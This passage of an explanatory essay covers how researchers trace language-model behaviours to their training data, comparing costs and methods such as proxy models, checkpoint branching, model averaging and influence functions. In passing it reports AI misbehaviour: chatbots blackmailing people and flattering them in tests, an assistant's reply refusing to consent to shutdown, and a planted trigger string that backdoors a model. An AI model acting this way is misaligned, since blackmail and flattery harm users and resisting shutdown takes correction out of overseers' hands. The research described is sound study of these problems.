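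At $2 an hour, 14 training runs of GPT-4.5 would cost about $5.2 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for all its research and development in 2024. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### Post-training and unknown culprits

These sums leave out post-training, which the experimenter also has to repeat for every model to explain a chatbot's behaviour. This was a minor expense for Tice and colleagues, whose main post-training stage covered about 4 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of what the models had already been trained on. Models that reason at length before answering need more post-training. Epoch assumed that the extra training for OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, took between 1 and 30 percent of the computation used for the models they were built on. At 30 percent, post-training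 would add $1.6 billion to the cost of the 14 runs of GPT-4.5. Those estimates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and developers may have increased the share since then.

The sums also assume that the researcher already suspects one source. Suppose she suspects ten, such as forum posts, novels and product reviews. Leaving out each in turn takes ten arms, plus one trained on everything. At seven runs per arm, that makes 77 runs, which would cost about $3 million with 6.9-billion-parameter models and $28 billion at the scale of GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so $28 billion would be almost nine months of its spending at that rate. If the ten sources differ in size and kind, each needs its own matched random control, which nearly doubles the total. If two of the sources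 each produce the same behaviour, none of these runs would reveal it, because every run includes at least one of them.

Retraining also takes processors away from other uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had access to computing power equal to about 1.19 million H100s. Using all of it, Anthropic would have needed six and a half days to repeat GPT-4.5's final training run and about three months to repeat it 14 times, during which it could not have served customers or trained a new model.

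### What research budgets could cover

A full experiment on a frontier model is therefore infeasible, but a smaller one might be possible. The released model can serve as one arm of the experiment, so the smallest version needs only one extra training run.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how retraining a large model would affect a developer's budget by comparing three companies' total spending on research computing with the cost of the final runs that produced their released models. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they used documents filed for stock-market listings in January 2026.

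| Company | Research computing | Share used by final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments at various scales, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. So if OpenAI had repeated the final training run of every model it released, leaving out some data each time, its research computing would have cost about 10 percent more. That is a lot to spend on explaining a behaviour, but companies already spend several times as much on runs that never become products.

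These percentages have wide margins of error. OpenAI's total comes from documents shown to investors, which included projections for the last months of the year. It also depends on Epoch's assumption that the company was spreading the cost of research computing over two years. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video generator, although that figure is a lower bound. A dollar buys fewer operations in experiments than in a final run, because experiments leave processors idle more often. Despite these uncertainties, final runs took a minority of the money at all three companies.

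With a single extra run, researchers could detect only a large effect, such as a model that stops blackmailing people. They could not distinguish a modest reduction in flattery from chance. A company that wants reliable statistics would do better to train many smaller models, and cost is a weak reason not to. Training one of Tice and colleagues' models took 20,000 GPU-hours, which Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025 could have supplied in about a minute.

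Even a safety team's share of the computing budget could pay for retraining experiments on smaller models. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). In one week of July, safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that week was typical and research took at least half of the bill, safety work used at least $267 million of computing in six months. That would pay for more than 400 experiments, each with 14 training runs of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but not for one run on the scale of GPT-4.5.

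Safety researchers also need their processors for other work. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, and that its share of computing therefore understates the effort involved. But a company with a budget like this could run a few such experiments every year if it considered the answers important enough.

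Tice and colleagues, who work outside the companies, could not afford to train with several seeds when each run cost $30,000 to $60,000. Cost therefore explains most of the caution in outside experiments and the absence of frontier-scale ones, but it doesn't explain why companies publish so few experiments at 7 billion parameters.

### What developers use ablations for

Developers do run many ablations, and Hugging Face has published how much computing its own took. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the making of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a phone. The main training run took 276,480 GPU-hours. The team used another 115,200 for more than 100 ablations before and during that run, and 46,080 for debugging and for a fault that forced it to restart the run after a trillion tokens. Together, the ablations and repairs took 161,280 GPU-hours, 58 percent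 as many as the main run.

Most of these ablations were tiny compared with the training run they were meant to inform. In the standard set-up, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which takes eight H100s about a day and a half and costs less than $600 at $2 an hour per GPU. Larger companies also save money this way. Kimi K2's developers ran some of their ablations of design choices for the Chinese trillion-parameter model on a model with 3 billion parameters.

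Hugging Face advises against testing a change that will neither help the model's intended use nor make training work better. This is sensible for a team with a deadline and limited processors, but it rules out almost any experiment meant to explain a model's behaviour. For example, finding out which documents caused an old model to flatter people does not make that model more useful, and it improves the next one only if the team acts on the answer.

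The 14 runs needed to test one suspected cause at 6.9 billion parameters would take 280,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than SmolLM3's main training run. A team the size of SmolLM3's would therefore have to choose between explaining one behaviour of an existing model and training a new one. Hugging Face also observes that teams which train a model every quarter improve much faster than teams which train one a year, so delaying the next model would slow a team's improvement. Staff is less of a constraint. By the playbook's estimate, two or three people with enough processors could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024.

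The routine ablations can't also explain a behaviour such as flattery, because they don't measure it. Hugging Face scored its small models on general knowledge, science, common sense, mathematics and code. Most of the tests checked only to which of several answers the model assigned the highest probability, since free writing is usually too difficult for a model after so little training. Flattery shows up in free conversation, so a developer could have run hundreds of ablations on the suspect forum posts without recording whether any of those models flattered anyone.

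### A cure without a diagnosis

A company whose chatbot has started to blackmail people in tests needs to stop the behaviour, and needs to know the cause only if that helps. Anthropic greatly reduced misbehaviour in its test scenarios by training on 3 million tokens of conversations about ethical dilemmas, a tiny amount of text compared with what is used in pretraining.

Tice and colleagues recommend much the same approach to developers. They found that adding documents about good AI had a larger effect than removing text about AI, so they suggest adding good examples instead of trying to remove every bad one. Adding documents requires no filter, so nobody has to decide which of hundreds of millions of web pages count as harmful. Developers can also do it after pretraining has finished. In their experiments, midtraining covered 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, and repeating only that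 part takes roughly a tenth as much compute as a whole run. Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven general tests by at most 4 points, a small but not negligible loss.

Looking for the cause can still be worthwhile because a fix may work in fewer situations than it seems to, as Anthropic found when it trained directly on scenarios like its blackmail test. A developer that doesn't know where the tendency came from can only guess which other situations to check. It will probably also train the next model on the same documents, and the old fix may not work on that model.

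Still, these benefits are uncertain and come later, whereas a fix is cheap and the company can test it immediately. If the fix works, the company has little reason to spend more. Diagnosis becomes attractive mainly when several fixes have failed, or when the company suspects that several problems share a source.

### Behaviours that small models don't have

The affordable experiments use models that may lack the behaviour researchers want to explain. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak for anything like the blackmail scenario. The researchers added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining just to prepare the models for questions with two options.

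If a small model trained on evil-AI stories never blackmails anyone, the stories may be harmless, or the model may be incapable of blackmail. Training more small models cannot show which is true. A researcher can instead study a simpler behaviour that small models do have, such as picking the threatening option from a list, but she has to assume it has the same origin as blackmail in large models.

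Developers face a milder version of this difficulty when they use small models to improve performance. Hugging Face has found that developers can safely rule out a change for a large model if it hurts a small one, but that a change that helps needs a longer test. Some of its own promising results did not carry over. But developers train the large model anyway and measure its performance, so they soon learn whether a change worked. Someone who has traced flattery to forum posts in a small model can't check that finding in a large one unless the developer leaves the posts out of its next large model. Even then, the next model will usually differ in many other ways, so a fall in flattery could have several causes.

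This is probably the best scientific reason for the shortage of experiments. It applies most strongly to complicated behaviours such as blackmail, and least to factual knowledge, which small models can show on a simple test. That is partly why removing dangerous biology from the training data worked as an experiment at 6.9 billion parameters.

### Data that outsiders cannot see

People outside a company face a more basic obstacle, because they can't leave documents out of training data they don't have. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the data they train their chatbots on. Many developers of open-weight models don't either, so anyone can download the finished parameters but only the developer can repeat the training. An outsider can retrain another model on public web text, as Tice and colleagues did, but the result is only indirect evidence about Claude or ChatGPT.

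Outsiders also can't tell how many experiments the companies have already run. Hugging Face warns that published accounts of training show only what worked. A company has little to announce if removing a source changes nothing, and it may find a change awkward to publish because it would have to describe data that it normally keeps secret. Retraining experiments may therefore be less rare inside companies than the published record suggests. The companies' large budgets for unexplained research could cover such experiments, though this is no evidence that they exist.

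Disclosure rules have done little to change this. Several recent American state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out. A company can do so without ever having tested where a behaviour came from. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The summary might help a researcher guess which data caused a behaviour, but testing the guess by retraining requires the data itself. The safety frameworks that the leading developers had published by 2025 dealt mainly with a finished model's capabilities and whether its safeguards work. Such tests can show that a model blackmails people without anyone investigating which training documents led to the behaviour.

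In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide up their computing power. The last of these would show what share of computing power goes to safety, but not whether any of that share goes to finding the causes of a model's behaviour. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. If they asked, these evaluators could at least find out whether a claim about a model's training rests on a data ablation.

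### What fully open models make possible

A few developers publish everything needed to retrain their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle, released OLMo 3 in 2025 along with its training data, its code and versions of the model saved during training. Anyone with enough processors can delete a set of documents and retrain the model without them, without asking permission or guessing how it was originally trained.

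Fourteen training runs of the largest OLMo 3 model would still cost roughly $20 to $39 million. A government institute or a large company could pay that, but very few universities could. Restarting from a saved version is cheaper, but that version has already been trained on the earlier data.

The post-training data may be the more useful part for now, because experiments on it cost much less. Researchers studying models' reports on their own internal activity used it to leave out one domain of preference pairs at a time. Tice and colleagues post-trained their own models on 2.15 million conversations from OLMo 3's collection, so they did not have to invent a procedure and could check whether effects from pretraining survive in something like a finished assistant.

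The model trained throughout on documents about well-behaved AIs became slightly worse after the borrowed post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which were about AIs that resist the temptation to deceive people or seize power, and OLMo 3's safety examples, most of which concern users who ask for something toxic or dangerous. A company with different safety training might have seen the effect of pretraining grow instead of shrink.

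An experiment on OLMo can show that training on a certain kind of text makes OLMo flatter people. Whether the same kind of text explains flattery in Claude depends on how much of it Claude's training data contained and how Anthropic's post-training changed the model's behaviour. Only Anthropic has the data to check this.

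## Running the retraining experiment at lower cost

Testing one suspected cause of a behaviour in 6.9-billion-parameter models takes about 14 training runs, or 280,000 GPU-hours. Researchers can reduce the compute needed by training smaller models, repeating only the last part of training, putting several experiments into one run, or training on pieces of the corpus separately and combining the results. All four approaches still involve training, unlike methods that use a finished model's gradients to estimate the effect of removing data. Each also relies on an assumption about how models learn that may not hold for the behaviour being studied.

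### Smaller models as stand-ins

The simplest way to lower the cost is to train small proxy models with and without the suspected data, and assume that removing the data would change a large model in the same direction. Shrinking both the model and its training text by a factor of ten cuts the computation by a factor of a hundred. A 690-million-parameter version of one of Tice and colleagues' models would take roughly 200 GPU-hours to train instead of 20,000, so training 14 of them would cost between $4,200 and $8,400.

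Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested the assumption on ten sets of training text, most of them from a single source such as Wikipedia, books or scientific papers. They trained a 57-million-parameter model and a 760-million-parameter model on each set, using 175 times as much computation for the larger one, and compared the two sizes' prediction errors on six kinds of test text. On general web text, differences between the small models' errors accounted for 99 percent of the variation between the large models' errors. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, they accounted for 65 percent. Even smaller proxies, trained with 370 times less computation than the large models, were noticeably worse at predicting the large models' errors on SQuAD and on a set of trivia questions.

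These results are encouraging, but Wikipedia and scientific papers are very different training sets, so their effects are easy to tell apart. A data ablation usually removes only a small part of a corpus, and the smaller the difference between two corpora, the more easily chance or a change of scale can reverse their ranking.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) came closer to a real ablation. Their 25 corpora included a public corpus and versions of it without computer code, without code or mathematics, and without text from Reddit. They trained models of 14 sizes on every corpus, with three seeds each, or 1,050 models in total. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether results from small models correctly predicted which corpus would give a 1-billion-parameter model the higher average score on ten tests.

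Models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two corpora about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, using roughly 2 percent of the computation needed for the larger models. Across the 300 possible pairs, that means about 60 wrong decisions, probably mostly between corpora with similar effects. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes, but none did better for the same amount of computation.

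The amount of computation needed to predict the winner depended heavily on the test. Models trained with 100,000 times less computation were enough for an easy set of school science questions, but for a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves gave useful predictions.

Experiments on small models also predict the direction of an effect better than its size. When Bordt and Pawelczyk added test answers to the training data of four models, the larger models' scores rose more. If removing forum posts lowers flattery by 3 points in a small model, the fall in a large one could be much bigger or smaller.

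### When small models rank data wrongly

Even the direction of an effect can depend on how the researcher trains the proxy model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained 125-million-parameter models on a web corpus and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The original corpus gave better results at one ordinary learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher one.

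The researchers explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step of size η. The change in prediction error on the test text is roughly

−η (g_test · g_train) + ½η² (g_train · H g_train)

Here g_train is the gradient of the error on the training text, the direction of parameter change that raises that error fastest. The gradient for the test text is g_test, and H describes how the test error curves as the parameters change. The first term lowers the test error when the two gradients point the same way, so that learning the training text also helps with the test text. At a low learning rate this term determines which dataset is better, but the second term grows with the square of the learning rate and can reverse the order at a higher one.

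They therefore recommend training small proxy models at a very low learning rate. They ranked 23 datasets using proxies, then compared that ranking with one from 1-billion-parameter models whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. When they lowered the proxies' learning rate to a thirtieth of a common value, the rank correlation rose above 0.95, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

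This remedy suits a developer who is choosing data and will later tune a large model's settings to that data. It is less useful for tracing a behaviour, because the researchers judged the datasets by prediction error. A model that takes such small steps learns little and would hardly produce conversations that anyone could check for flattery.

### Behaviours that the proxy never shows

A proxy can't reveal the cause of a behaviour it never shows, such as blackmail. Bordt and Pawelczyk included 180 million tokens of artificial mathematics problems in their four models' training data. The models with 546 million parameters or more learned to solve such problems, but the one with 179 million failed even the simplest. If the experiment had used only models of the smallest size, training on the problems would have seemed to have no effect on the ability to solve them.

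A more sensitive measurement sometimes makes small models better predictors of large ones. On two tests where Khaddaj and colleagues' small models did no better than guessing, their prediction errors were still correlated with those of the large models. Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that small models gave to correct answers, instead of how often they ranked the correct answer first. On five sets of tests, including two of programming, this predicted more than 80 percent of the comparisons with 0.01 percent of the computation.

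A researcher could likewise compare the probabilities a small model assigns to a flattering reply and a blunt one, long before the model can hold a conversation. This seems reasonable for flattery, which is largely a matter of wording. It is less convincing for blackmail. A small model may assign a higher probability to a threatening letter because it was trained on more thrillers, which doesn't show whether a larger model would send one.

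Another option is to train the full-size model on less text. Hugging Face did this in some of its ablations for SmolLM3, using 100 billion tokens instead of the final 11 trillion, which took less than a hundredth of the computation. The test model is then the same size as the final one, but it will still lack any behaviour that appears late in training.

Stopping unpromising runs early helps less in an ablation than in a search for the best run, because an ablation needs the final result of every arm, including the worse one. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast the rest of a training run from its first fifth. In searches for the best of a group of pretraining runs, using the forecasts to choose which run to finish took 33.5 to 42.6 percent less training than continuing the current leaders.

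### Restarting from a saved checkpoint

A researcher can keep the model at its original size and repeat only the last part of its training. She takes a checkpoint that the developer saved partway through and continues training one copy on the original data and another on the same data without the suspected documents. If she starts from a checkpoint saved after 90 percent of the tokens, each copy needs a tenth of the computation of a full run.

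The two experiments measure different things. Let T(θ, D) be the model that results from training on data D, starting from parameters θ. Removing documents z from the whole run has the effect

f(T(θ₀, D without z)) − f(T(θ₀, D))

where θ₀ is the random starting point. Branching at a checkpoint θₜ has the effect

f(T(θₜ, D_late without z)) − f(T(θₜ, D_late))

where D_late is the data that remains after the checkpoint. Both branches start from θₜ, and any suspected documents in the earlier data have already influenced it.

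Suppose a developer spread 1,000 flattering forum posts evenly through the training data. If a researcher branches from a checkpoint about 90% of the way through training and removes the remaining posts, her experiment compares a model trained on all 1,000 with one trained on about 900. If a few hundred were enough to teach flattery, she will find no effect, even though a model trained on none of them might not flatter anyone.

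Bordt and Pawelczyk faced this limit when they wanted to study what text a model can reproduce when certain passages are missing from its entire training. They could not simulate this from a checkpoint already trained on the passages many times. Leaving the passages out for 100 more training steps had no significant effect on what the model had memorised.

Models forget some of their training data. In the same project, a model's prediction error on a newly inserted batch of text fell sharply after it was trained on the batch, then drifted back towards the level of a model that had never been trained on it. Repetition made the effect last longer, and test questions that the researchers inserted 144 times during the second seventh of training still had a detectable effect when training ended. A behaviour that thousands of documents reinforce is more like the repeated questions than the single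 batch, so further training without those documents probably won't erase it.

Branching works well when the suspected data enters only after the checkpoint. If a developer suspects a source added in midtraining, she can restart from the end of pretraining and leave that source out completely. The experiments on OLMo's preference pairs used this method. If leaving the source out doesn't change the behaviour, similar text in pretraining may already have produced it.

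Heineman and colleagues note that some developers also test candidate datasets by adding them in midtraining, to estimate how useful they would be for training from scratch. This may overestimate a dataset's effect on behaviour, because text can have more effect late in training, as Tice and colleagues found with documents about well-behaved AIs.

Branches from one checkpoint usually differ less by chance than complete runs do, because small changes matter less late in training than early on. A researcher may therefore need fewer branches than complete runs to detect an effect. But the branches all share the same early training, so if the original run was an outlier, they will probably be outliers too.

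### Many experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the compute in a different way, by carrying out ten experiments during a single training run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, which took 15 days on eight H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Ten separate runs would have taken 28,800 GPU-hours. For comparison, they used the public OLMo 2 model, which had the same starting parameters and the same data in the same order, apart from the changes made for the experiments.

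Each experiment altered different text and used its own measurement. In one, the researchers added articles about invented subjects, such as a Martian government, and tested whether the model learned the facts. In another, they altered about 0.1 percent of the data to teach the model to repeat a user's prompt whenever a particular string of symbols appeared. Together, the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8 percent of the data.

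Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier work by other researchers or by Bordt's own group, and all five reproduced the original findings. In one, the model could complete 74 percent of a set of passages that the researchers had removed from its training data, in line with what Liu and colleagues had found. The ten experiments had little effect on the model's general abilities. It correctly answered 55.2 percent of test questions unaffected by the experiments, compared with 55.5 percent for the original model.

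The design assumes that the experiments don't interfere with one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk define this precisely. Let Yᵢ be the result of experiment i. The experiments are independent if Yᵢ has the same probability distribution whether experiment i runs alone or with any combination of the others. Checking every combination of ten experiments would take about a thousand training runs, so the researchers devised a cheaper test:

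1. Take a checkpoint of the original model and train it for 100 steps, replacing about 1 percent of the data with data from one experiment.
2. Measure the results of all the experiments, not just that one.
3. Repeat this for each experiment, and once more with the data from all of them together.
4. Compare any unexpected changes with the normal fluctuation of the same measurements over 2,000 steps of unaltered training.

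To confirm that the test can detect interference, they applied it to ten standard benchmarks, where they expected to find some. Training on the answers to an easy set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points. They found no significant effect of any of their own experiments on another, and the results were similar with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The interference test is itself a branching experiment, so it can miss interactions that build up over a whole training run. It also works only for data that the researcher can add, so Bordt and Pawelczyk had to leave out the experiment with the deleted passages, the only one of the ten that tested the effect of removing data.

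### Could a removed topic share a run?

Most of the changes in that run were small insertions or replacements. Of the 3.7 billion altered tokens, 2.6 billion were ordinary text from the same source as the rest of the training data. Only about 0.55 percent of the data became noticeably different in kind. By contrast, the filters for text about AI and for text about dangerous biology each removed roughly 8 or 9 percent of the pretraining data. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that changing a significant fraction of the data for one experiment may alter the model's overall behaviour and so affect the other experiments.

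A researcher might be able to remove text about biology and text about AI from the same training run if she wanted only to measure the model's knowledge of each subject. A model's score on questions about viruses probably depends very little on whether it was trained on text about robots. But flattery could come from forum posts, product reviews or both. If she removes both sources from one model's training data and flattery falls, she can't tell which was responsible.

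Some of the experiments in the shared run could also make their comparisons within a single trained model. To study memorisation, Bordt and Pawelczyk randomly divided dialogues into 29 groups of 4,000, varied how often each dialogue appeared and what kind of secret it contained, and compared the groups. Chance differences between training runs affect all of those groups together. An experiment that removes a topic can't make this kind of comparison, because a model trained without forum posts has only one rate of flattery and must be compared with other models.

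She can still share runs by using a factorial design, a standard method in agriculture and medicine. Suppose she trains 16 models: four on everything, four without forum posts, four without product reviews, and four without either. She can then compare the eight models trained on forum posts with the eight that were not, and do the same for reviews. With a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, she could detect an average effect of about 2.8 points in each comparison. Testing the two sources separately at similar precision would take 21 models, even if both tests used the same models trained on everything.

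The factorial design also measures the interaction between the sources, but an interaction would have to reach about 5.6 points before she could detect it as reliably as the effect of a single source. She could still detect when two sources each produce most of the flattery by themselves, which she would miss if she left out one source at a time.

### Training on parts and averaging the models

Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, reuse training in another way. They divide a corpus into equal parts, start from one partly trained model, and train a separate copy on each part. To imitate a model trained on several parts together, they average the copies' parameters:

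θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

Once each part of the data has its own model, a researcher can imitate training on any combination of parts by averaging their models, which takes almost no computation. Ten parts need ten training runs instead of the 1,023 required to train on every combination.

The researchers started with a 130-million-parameter model trained on 42 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. They trained copies of it for a billion tokens each on parts of a collection of academic papers or on topics from Wikipedia. Then they compared models made by averaging these copies with models trained on two or three parts together, measuring how well each predicted nine kinds of outside text. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.96 for 50 pairs of academic parts, 0.95 for 50 groups of three, and 0.99 for 20 pairs of Wikipedia topics.

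Averages of small models also predicted which pairs of academic fields would be best for models with 1.1 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.93. Small models trained on the actual pairs did slightly worse, at 0.91. Evaluating all 231 pairs of 22 fields by averaging took 640 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 2,688 for training on every pair.

The correlations depended on how the researchers averaged. When fields differed in size, the best predictions for pairs of academic fields came from averaging within each field first and then between the two, which gave both equal weight. For pairs of an academic field and a Wikipedia topic, averaging all the small parts at once worked better, which gave the larger field more weight. Using the wrong method lowered the correlation from about 0.98 to between 0.81 and 0.85. A researcher who can't afford to train on the real mixtures may not know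 which method to use.

Despite its title, the study also did not test the most obvious ablation, which is removing a source without replacing it. Na and colleagues compared mixtures with the same number of parts, such as one pair with another. They did not check whether averaging predicts the effect of removing a part, which would mean comparing, for example, an average of ten parts with an average of nine.

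### What averaging leaves out

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, calculated where averaging goes wrong. Suppose two parts of the corpus have equal shares. Let g₁ and g₂ be their gradients at the shared starting point, and let H₁ and H₂ describe how each part's error curves there. The averaged model and the model trained on the mixture then differ by approximately

⅛ s² (H₁ − H₂)(g₁ − g₂)

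where s is the learning rate times the number of steps. To a first approximation the two models are therefore the same, and the difference grows with the square of the amount of training. It disappears if both parts push the parameters in the same direction.

The difference arises because what a model learns from one part of a mixture depends on what it learns from the other. A copy trained only on a treatise on French verse, for example, lacks the French it would have learned from other pages. Averaging is therefore least reliable when parts of the corpus depend on each other.

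Wang and colleagues tested averaging on much larger models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, of which only 1.4 billion are active for each token. Starting from a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model, they trained four copies on 5 billion tokens each of mathematics, code, instructions, or web and other text. They used averages of these copies to predict how 12 midtraining mixtures would rank, then trained a model on each mixture to check. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.92 for the overall score, but only 0.72 for language understanding. Their search used 20 billion training tokens, compared with 2 trillion for the company's usual trials.

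*Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran a stricter check with 96 models of 1.7 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures. Averages of seven specialised models predicted the ranking of the 96 models with a correlation of 0.81. The averaging method took about 212 billion training tokens, while 112 separately trained proxies needed 1,344 billion to predict the ranking as well.

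Among the best quarter of the mixtures, however, the correlation fell to 0.59, and on general language tests it was zero. The separately trained proxies did no better there, so the real differences may have been too small to measure. A data ablation usually compares two similar mixtures, so the result for the best quarter is more relevant than the overall figure. Li and colleagues also warn that a source's effect is hard to estimate when it makes up a very small share of the data.

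Averaged models are better for ranking mixtures than for measuring effects. In the 1.7-billion-parameter experiment, they reached only 68 percent of the mathematics scores of models trained on the same mixtures. If an averaged model flattered less, the averaging itself might be the reason. Every copy also shares the same early training, so averaging, like branching, can't remove anything the starting model has already learned.

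### Choosing a design

| Question | Cheapest suitable design | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does removing a source change a fact or skill that small models can learn? | Small proxy models | A larger model may respond differently |
| Did a source used only in midtraining or post-training cause a behaviour? | Branching from a checkpoint before that stage | Earlier text may have taught the same behaviour |
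| How often must a model read a fact or phrase to learn it? | Several small experiments in one run | Another experiment may affect the result |
| Which of many broad sources most improves predictions of some kind of text? | Separate training and averaging | Sources may depend on each other |
| Does either of two sources cause a behaviour, or do they act together? | A factorial set of proxy models | Small interactions need many more runs |
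| Did a topic that runs through all of pretraining cause a behaviour found only in large models? | None: retrain a large model from the start | Cost |

The developer of the flattering chatbot could first train a factorial set of small models and compare the probabilities they assign to flattering and blunt replies. If the forum posts seemed to have an unusually large effect, she could then afford to train a few larger models from scratch without them. The question about Claude and stories of evil AIs belongs in the last row of the table.

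## Estimating the effect of removal without retraining

Small proxy models and shared runs reduce the compute needed to test a few suspected sources, but nobody can train a separate model for each of a hundred million documents. Training data attribution methods instead give each document a score that estimates the effect of removing it. The best-known of these methods, influence functions, requires only a finished model and its training data.

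### The influence function

Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average prediction error on N training items as small as possible. If ℓ_j(θ) is the error on item j, this average is

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ_j(θ)

Suppose one item, z, gets slightly more weight, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε ℓ_z(θ). The slope is zero at the lowest point, so the new best parameters θ(ε) satisfy

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ_z(θ(ε)) = 0

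Differentiating this at ε = 0 shows how fast the best parameters move as the weight changes:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply J curves in every direction. Removing z lowers its weight by 1/N, so the predicted change in a behaviour f is

f(θ without z) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z

The gradient ∇ℓ_z is the direction that raises the error on z fastest, and removing z moves the parameters roughly that way. The inverse Hessian shrinks this movement in directions where it would sharply raise the error on the other items, and enlarges it where it would have little effect on that error. The gradient of the behaviour, ∇f, converts the movement into a change in f.

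The formula works well on a simple model, a single number θ that predicts how many compliments a forum post contains. If the error is half the squared difference between θ and the actual count, the best θ is the average count and H is 1. If 1,000 posts average 3 compliments each, θ is 3. For a post with 13 compliments, the gradient is 3 − 13 = −10, so the formula predicts that removing the post lowers θ by 10/1,000 = 0.01. Averaging the other 999 posts shows that the actual decrease is 0.01001.

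### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The estimate matches this closely only if the error is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and training has reached that point. Retraining then ends in the same place wherever it starts, so any movement must come from removing the item. The last digit still differed because the estimate is exact only for a tiny change in the item's weight.

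A neural network's loss has many minima, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the Hessian H may then have no inverse, which leaves the formula undefined. Researchers therefore replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation with no negative curvature, and add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction so that an inverse exists.

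Bae and colleagues worked out what the repaired formula estimates, and named it the proximal Bregman response function. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) writes it for a group of items S, as the parameters θ that minimise

(1/N) Σ D(new output, old output) + ε Σ ℓ_i(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The middle sum covers only the items in S. For a removal, ε is negative, so this term favours parameters that predict those items badly. D measures how far the model's output on each training item has moved from its old output, and the last term measures how far the parameters have moved from their old values, θ₀. The estimate therefore describes the effect of pushing a finished model away from certain items while changing as little else as possible.

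For some purposes this is an advantage, because it leaves out the effect of further training on the other data, which Bae and colleagues regard as a nuisance. But a researcher tracing the origin of a behaviour wants to know how a model would have developed without the data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, expect the method to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits, because it covers only small adjustments to the finished model.

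### Making it affordable

A model with d parameters has a Hessian with d² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of d³ operations. Even a 67-million-parameter model, like those in Dai and colleagues' grammar study, has a Hessian with about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) avoids writing out this table. It treats each layer separately. The gradient for a weight in a layer is the value coming in, multiplied by the gradient at the output. EK-FAC assumes that these two quantities vary independently, so the layer's curvature splits into a matrix A for the inputs and a matrix S for the outputs:

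H_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, with inverse A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a curvature matrix with 10¹² entries, but A and S have only a million entries each. The eigenvalue correction then uses real gradients to remeasure the curvature along each direction that A and S define.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influences in models of up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was 300 million. In one test, they looked for pretraining passages that supported a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, and one was about bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which the spaceship computer Hal seems lonely and pleads with the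 crew to stay, and another was about a man close to death in a desert.

This gives only limited support to the idea that Claude learned from science fiction to protect itself. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the response function rather than against retraining. They searched only a fraction of the corpus, and they calculated influences on the pretrained model, not the finished assistant. They also found that influence was usually spread over many passages, so deleting the scene with Hal would probably change very little.

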